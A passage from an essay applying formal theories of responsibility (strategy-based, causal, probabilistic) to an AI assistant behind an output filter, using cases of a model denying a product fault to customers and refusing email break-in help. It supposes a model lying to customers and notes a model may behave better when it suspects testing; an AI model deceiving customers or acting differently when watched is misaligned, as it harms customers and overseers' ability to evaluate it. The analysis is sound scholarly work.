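The user who asked about the email account sees a refusal, which could be the model's own or the filter's replacement. The operator can tell which by reading the model's draft in the logs. Turning off an output filter reveals little more about a single reply, because the filter acts only after the model has finished the draft. Turning it off matters more in a long conversation, where a replaced reply becomes part of the text the model reads next. If the safeguard removes tokens or changes internal activity,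 there may be no untouched draft to read. An engineer then has to turn the safeguard off and run the model again, preferably with the same random numbers.

Even the model's own refusals may depend on the filter, if the model expected the filter to block any other response. Suppose 1,000 users make similar requests, and the model refuses 940 while the filter catches the other 60. An engineer then turns the filter off, tells the model so, and repeats the requests. If refusals fall to 700, about 240 of the original refusals seem to have depended on the model expecting to be blocked. If they stay near 940, the model was probably not relying on the filter. The test is imperfect because a model that learns its safeguards are off may suspect it is being tested and behave better than usual.

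The filter may also have influenced the model during training. If the developers used its outputs to score answers, turning it off now won't remove that influence. To measure it, the engineer would have to compare the model with one trained without those scores. Even a large difference wouldn't show that today's refusal should be attributed to the filter, just as a strict upbringing doesn't show that an adult's honesty should be attributed to her parents. Reid, however, might have drawn that conclusion in both cases.

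Wolf would require that the refusal came from the model and that the model refused for the right reasons. The engineer could test the reasons with three new requests. In the first, the user is locked out of his own account. In the second, the ex-partner has asked him to recover hers and can confirm it. The third describes the original plan without alarming words. A model that was protecting the ex-partner should help with the first two and still refuse the third.

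## How formal definitions of responsibility treat a filtered model

Some AI researchers have used logic, game theory or causal models to define responsibility precisely enough for a program to apply the definition. They want to determine who is responsible when several people and machines produce a bad outcome together, and some of them want AI systems to consider their own responsibility before acting. The definitions differ on whether to accept the principle of alternate possibilities. Some hold an agent responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome, while others require instead that it caused the outcome. The two kinds of definition lead to opposite verdicts on the heater assistant behind a replacement filter.

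### Having a strategy to prevent the outcome

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent had a strategy, at some point in the process, that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. They trace this reading to Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2019), among others. In one of their examples, American nuclear missiles launch only if the president authorises it and two officers turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each alone could have prevented it.

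Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, write the definition as a formula for agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be their actions, and let $O$ be true when the bad outcome occurs. In slightly different notation from theirs, agent $i$ is responsible if and only if

$$O(v_1,\dots,v_n)\ \land\ \exists x_i\,\forall x_{i+1}\cdots\forall x_n\ \neg O(v_1,\dots,v_{i-1},x_i,\dots,x_n)$$

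The bad outcome happened, and given what the earlier agents had done, $i$ had an action that would have prevented it no matter what the later agents did.

Several of these papers credit the principle to Frankfurt. Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls it "Frankfurt's definition of responsibility". Frankfurt stated the principle to refute it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it was already a standard assumption in Greek, medieval and early modern thought. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, acknowledge in a footnote that Frankfurt built examples in which the definition fails, but they still use it. The misattribution doesn't affect the theorems, but the cited work contains the best-known counterexample to the definition.

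### The filtered fault question in symbols

Let $M$ mean that the model denies the fault, $F$ that the filter substitutes a denial, and $D$ that the customer gets a false answer. The filter acts exactly when the model does not deny the fault, and the customer gets a false answer if either of them supplies one:

$$F = \neg M \qquad\qquad D = M \lor F$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $D = M \lor \neg M$, which is true whatever the model does. The model therefore had no strategy to prevent the false answer, so it is not responsible for that answer on this definition. It may still be responsible for writing the denial, since it could have prevented $M$ by admitting the fault.

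The definition is also lenient when the filter is unreliable. Suppose the filter catches only one admission in a hundred, at random. An admission would almost certainly have reached the customer, but the model could not have guaranteed it. So under the definition, the model is still not responsible for the false answer, which is very hard to accept.

One remedy is to ask whether the agent made its best effort. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, but each is responsible for not doing the one thing that might have helped. On this approach, the assistant would be responsible if the filter is unreliable but not if it is perfect. Mohsen and Naumov think the idea makes sense only for agents who act once and simultaneously, so it would have to be developed further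 to cover a long conversation.

Having a strategy is also not enough for responsibility if the agent doesn't know what it is. In Naumov and Tao's example, Alice holds out two straws and Bob picks one. One straw would give him the result he wants, but we can't blame him for picking the other, because he can't tell them apart. Naumov and Tao therefore discuss definitions that require the agent to know its strategy. If the filter would have missed an admission that used the word "defect", but the model had no way to know this, the model had a strategy only in the sense that Bob did.

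### Responsibility gaps

The term "responsibility gap" often refers to harm done by something that lacks moral agency, as many people think AI systems do. In the work on strategies, it instead refers to outcomes for which no single agent is responsible, even if all the agents involved are competent adults.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion* gives the example of a prisoner on death row who asks for clemency. In many American states, both a board and the governor have to agree to grant it. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA evidence later proves his innocence. Neither the board nor the governor is responsible, because the board could not have guaranteed his survival if the governor might have refused too, and the governor could not overrule the board.

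A replacement filter creates a gap of this kind. Let $I$ mean that the operator installs the filter, a decision it makes before the model answers. The filter now acts only if it is installed, so $F = I \land \neg M$, and $D$ simplifies to $M \lor I$.

| Operator | Model | Does the customer get a false answer? | Who could have guaranteed otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the filter | Denies the fault | Yes | Nobody |
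| Installs the filter | Admits the fault | Yes | Nobody |
| Leaves it out | Denies the fault | Yes | The model |
| Leaves it out | Admits the fault | No | |

The second row has the worst result. The model told the truth and the operator's filter replaced it with a lie. Yet the operator does not count as responsible, because leaving out the filter would not have guaranteed that the model was honest.

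Jiang and Naumov offer a partial answer with second-order responsibility. An agent has it if nobody is responsible for the harm in the ordinary way, but that agent could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any harm. Their example has the same structure as the table. Two factories stand on a river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the first factory dumps its waste, the fish die whatever the second does, and neither factory could have guaranteed their survival. But if the first had held back, the second would have been responsible for any deaths, so the first has second-order responsibility. The heater company is in the position of the first factory. Jiang and Naumov prove that when $n$ agents act once each in order, somebody is always responsible at the $n$th order or lower, so with only an operator and a model, somebody is always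 responsible at the first or second order.

Mohsen and Naumov describe a more direct way to hold the operator responsible. Under their definition, someone is responsible for "seeing to" a harm if their action removed the last possibility of avoiding it. The operator did that by installing the filter, whatever the model wrote afterwards. This gives the right verdict when the filter replaced an admission. But when the model lied and the filter never acted, the definition still makes the operator responsible for the false answer because they installed the filter, and it doesn't make the model responsible.

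The operator avoids ordinary responsibility in the table only because it has just two options there. A real company could also keep the assistant offline, or install a filter that replaces any denial with the product record. Either would guarantee that the assistant did not mislead the customer, so once we add these options, the operator is responsible whenever the assistant does mislead the customer. Naumov and Tao prove a general result for decision processes that have two possible outcomes and in which everyone can see what has happened so far. Such a process has no responsibility gaps if and only if, however it unfolds, some agent at some point can guarantee either outcome. They call this an elected dictatorship. An operator that can choose between a filter that always lies and one that always tells the truth is a dictator in their sense from the start.

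A safety filter has the reverse effect. In the email example, the user gets instructions for breaking into the account only if the model writes them and the filter lets them through. Either could prevent the harm, so both count as responsible if it happens. Mohsen and Naumov call this two-oversight and recommend it as a design principle for teams of AI agents, because one agent can then catch another's mistake. This is a sensible way to design systems but an odd account of moral responsibility, since it makes a filter responsible if the designer lists it as an agent, even though nobody resents a filter. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion* says in a footnote that responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass, for now, to their owners and manufacturers.

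### Causing the outcome

Braham and van Hees (2009), in a draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, say that someone is responsible for an outcome if they chose autonomously, their conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The last condition, which resembles the principle of alternate possibilities, requires a reasonable opportunity to avoid causing the outcome. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, neither could have saved him. But each could have avoided being a cause of his death by not shooting, as Braham and van Hees point out in a passage from their later version, quoted in McHugh's *Moral Responsibility* (2020).

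A definition like this needs a theory of causation that can handle back-ups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, explain one with an example in which Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy was ready to throw his own rock if she didn't, so the bottle would have broken anyway. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold fixed what Billy actually did, which was nothing, and ask what would have happened if neither had thrown. The bottle would have survived. In general, an event is a cause if we can hold some other facts at their actual values and find that the outcome then depends on the event. (A further condition removes anything unnecessary from the cause.)

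In the fault question, the model denied the fault and the filter did nothing, so $M$ was true and $F$ was false. If we hold $F$ at false, $D = M \lor F$ reduces to $D = M$, so the customer would not have got a false answer without the model's denial. The denial is therefore a cause of the false answer, and the model can be responsible for it under a causal definition.

The two verdicts differ because the strategy definitions hold fixed the filter's *rule*, which is to act whenever the model admits the fault, while the causal definition holds fixed what the filter *did*. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) uses passive responsibility, under which an agent is responsible if it could have prevented the outcome with all the other agents' strategies held fixed. The filter's strategy is its rule, so the model is again not responsible. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility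 Allocation* (2021) defines strategic and causal responsibility as separate notions.

Sartorio ties responsibility to actual causes, so she would presumably prefer to hold fixed what the filter did. Frankfurt presumably would too, since he thought we should ignore facts like the presence of a filter that didn't intervene.

### Beckers on Jones and Black

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) proposes that an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He tests this on a version of Frankfurt's example taken from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Jones poisons Smith. Black would have given Jones a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith if, and only if, Jones had not used poison. Jones shoots only if Black manipulates him, and Smith dies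 if he is poisoned or shot. With $M$ for the poisoning and $F$ for the shooting, these conditions give the equations of the filtered fault question.

Beckers compares three definitions of causation that allow for intermediate steps, and the poisoning caused Smith's death under all three. Jones also believed that Smith's death depended entirely on the poison. So Jones is responsible, and Beckers calls the causal structure of the case "entirely unproblematic".

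Braham and van Hees also say, in the abstract of their published 2012 version, that their theory covers the classic Frankfurt example. Beckers disagrees. Braham and van Hees represent each person by a strategy and use a single equation for the outcome, which leaves no room for the step in which Black watches Jones and then does nothing. In the equation, Smith dies if Jones poisons him or Black adopts his plan. Both men then count as causes of the death, although Black never touched anyone. Braham and van Hees admit that their theory can't handle conditional plans like Black's, but say this is not a problem when discussing Jones. Beckers replies that they can't defend a theory by looking only at its sensible results. He also doubts that a plan, as opposed to an event, can cause anything.

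The same mistake is easy to make about the operator. The short equation $D = M \lor I$ was accurate enough for deciding who had a strategy, but it omits $F$, and with it the fact that the filter did not act. Under that equation, installing the filter appears to cause the false answer even when the model lied unaided. When we restore $F$, installing the filter is no longer a cause. The model had already supplied the denial, and the customer would have read the same one without the filter. The operator is still causally involved in another way, because it put the assistant on its website.

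Keeping the intermediate step can also cause problems. Suppose the model admits the fault and the filter replaces the admission. The admission triggered the filter, and the filter misled the customer, so a theory that only follows the causal chain would count the model's honesty as a cause of the false answer. Beckers finds the same absurdity in a case where one assassin does not shoot and a second therefore kills the victim. His definition counts an action as a cause only if some alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same route or part of it. The model's only alternative was to lie, which would have given the customer a false answer by part of the same route, so its honesty was not a cause.

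### Sharing responsibility between the model and the operator

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the two approaches and measure how much responsibility each agent has. For each group of agents, they keep that group's actions fixed and find the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the other agents could have achieved. An agent's share is the average amount by which this probability rises when the agent joins the group, over every order in which the agents could join. In their example, two self-driving cars collide on a snowy road after neither brakes. Braking would have given the first car an 80 per cent chance of stopping and the second a 40 per cent chance, so their shares are 0.64 and 0.24.

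We can apply this to a model that lies about a fault when its operator has installed a filter that would have replaced an admission. If we hold neither party's action fixed, the two could have brought the probability of a false answer down to 0. If we fix either party's action, the probability is 1. Whichever action we fix first therefore raises the probability from 0 to 1, and fixing the other adds nothing, so each party gets half the responsibility. If the model instead admits the fault and the filter replaces the admission, the model's share is 0 and the operator's is 1. This improves on the strategy definition, which treats an honest model and a lying one alike.

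But the operator still gets half the responsibility even though the filter did nothing, much as Black did in Braham and van Hees's version. The shares also depend on who counts as an agent. If we treat the filter as part of the surroundings and leave the operator out, the lowest achievable probability is 1 from the start, and the lying model's share falls from one half to zero. Mu and Najib do not claim to formalise moral responsibility, which they consider too complex and disputed.

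### What the model believed about the filter

Suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to a filter replacing an admission with a denial. Denying then raises the probability of a false answer from $p$ to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much the agent's action raised the probability of the bad outcome, and reduce it if the alternative would have placed a heavy burden on the agent. Without that reduction, the model's blameworthiness for denying is $1 - p$.

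Beckers adds a second term for how much the action raised the probability of *causing* the outcome. A denial would certainly cause the false answer and an admission would not, so this term is 1 before it is multiplied by $\alpha$, a weight for how much causing matters.

| Chance of replacement, as the model sees it | Blameworthiness without the second term | Responsibility with it |
|---|---|---|
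| 0 (it knows of no filter) | 1 | $1 + \alpha$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5 + \alpha$ |
| 1 (it is certain) | 0 | $\alpha$ |

For the case in the last row, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that if Jones were certain Black would succeed, he would not be blameworthy for Smith's death at all, although he caused and intended it. They defend this with the example of an election in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. If the army is sure to succeed, they say, it seems reasonable not to blame Jones for the result. They add that nobody could be sure of that in practice, so some blame would normally remain.

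Beckers replies with a firing squad in which every member expects the others to shoot. None of them thinks that holding fire would save the victim, so nobody would be responsible for his death, a result Beckers finds unacceptable. He argues that an agent should avoid causing a harm if it can do so without making the harm more likely. This seems right about the firing squad, and by the same reasoning a model that lies because it expects the filter to lie anyway is still partly responsible. Frankfurt might have been more forgiving, since he excused people who acted only because they could not have done otherwise. Neither formula includes the model's motive, so a model that lies reluctantly gets the same score as one that is glad of an excuse to lie.

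Beckers's belief condition reintroduces alternatives, but only as things the agent believes he could do. Jones is responsible partly because he believes he could have avoided committing the murder, even if Black had made that impossible. A greedily decoded model could also meet this condition if it represented an admission as something it might write.

McHugh questions whether an agent must cause an outcome to be responsible for it. In one case, a proposal needs two votes to pass, and the chair and the chief executive both vote against it. The secretary opens the chief executive's envelope first, declares the proposal defeated and never opens the other. The defeat bankrupts the company. The chair's vote had no effect, but the chair seems as responsible as the chief executive, since the order of opening was arbitrary. The heater company could create the same situation by sending a stock denial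 to everyone who asks about faults and discarding the assistant's draft unread. If the draft also denied the fault, it had no effect, but the assistant behaved no better than one whose lie reached the customer. McHugh considers saying that the chair is responsible only for an attempt. He also considers a weaker requirement, that for all the agent knew, its action made a difference.

### What the definitions take for granted

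We can't use these definitions to decide whether greedy decoding excuses the assistant. To test whether the denial caused the false answer, we set $M$ to false and see what follows, without asking whether the model could have produced anything else. The strategy definitions take the list of actions open to each agent as given. If we list "admit the fault" as an option, an unfiltered model is responsible for its denial even at temperature zero. An incompatibilist would say that the model never had that option.

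Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say in a footnote that they ignore determinism and assume that agents always have choices. Beckers assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. By that standard, only a malfunction can undermine control, so a system that uses greedy decoding controls its actions, but so does a pocket calculator. Braham and van Hees assume that their agents can plan and respond to reasons, which is much of what Fischer and Ravizza set out to explain.

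The belief conditions also require a probability that the model itself holds. An engineer could get a value for $p$ by asking the assistant how likely a filter is to replace its answer, or by testing whether its drafts change when its instructions describe a filter. Keshet could accept that value and every equation and still deny that the model believes anything or that $M$ stands for an act. Granting that the model has beliefs and that $M$ stands for an act would still not show that the assistant is to blame, because Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame. Blame also depends on how bad the outcome was and how burdensome the alternatives would have been.
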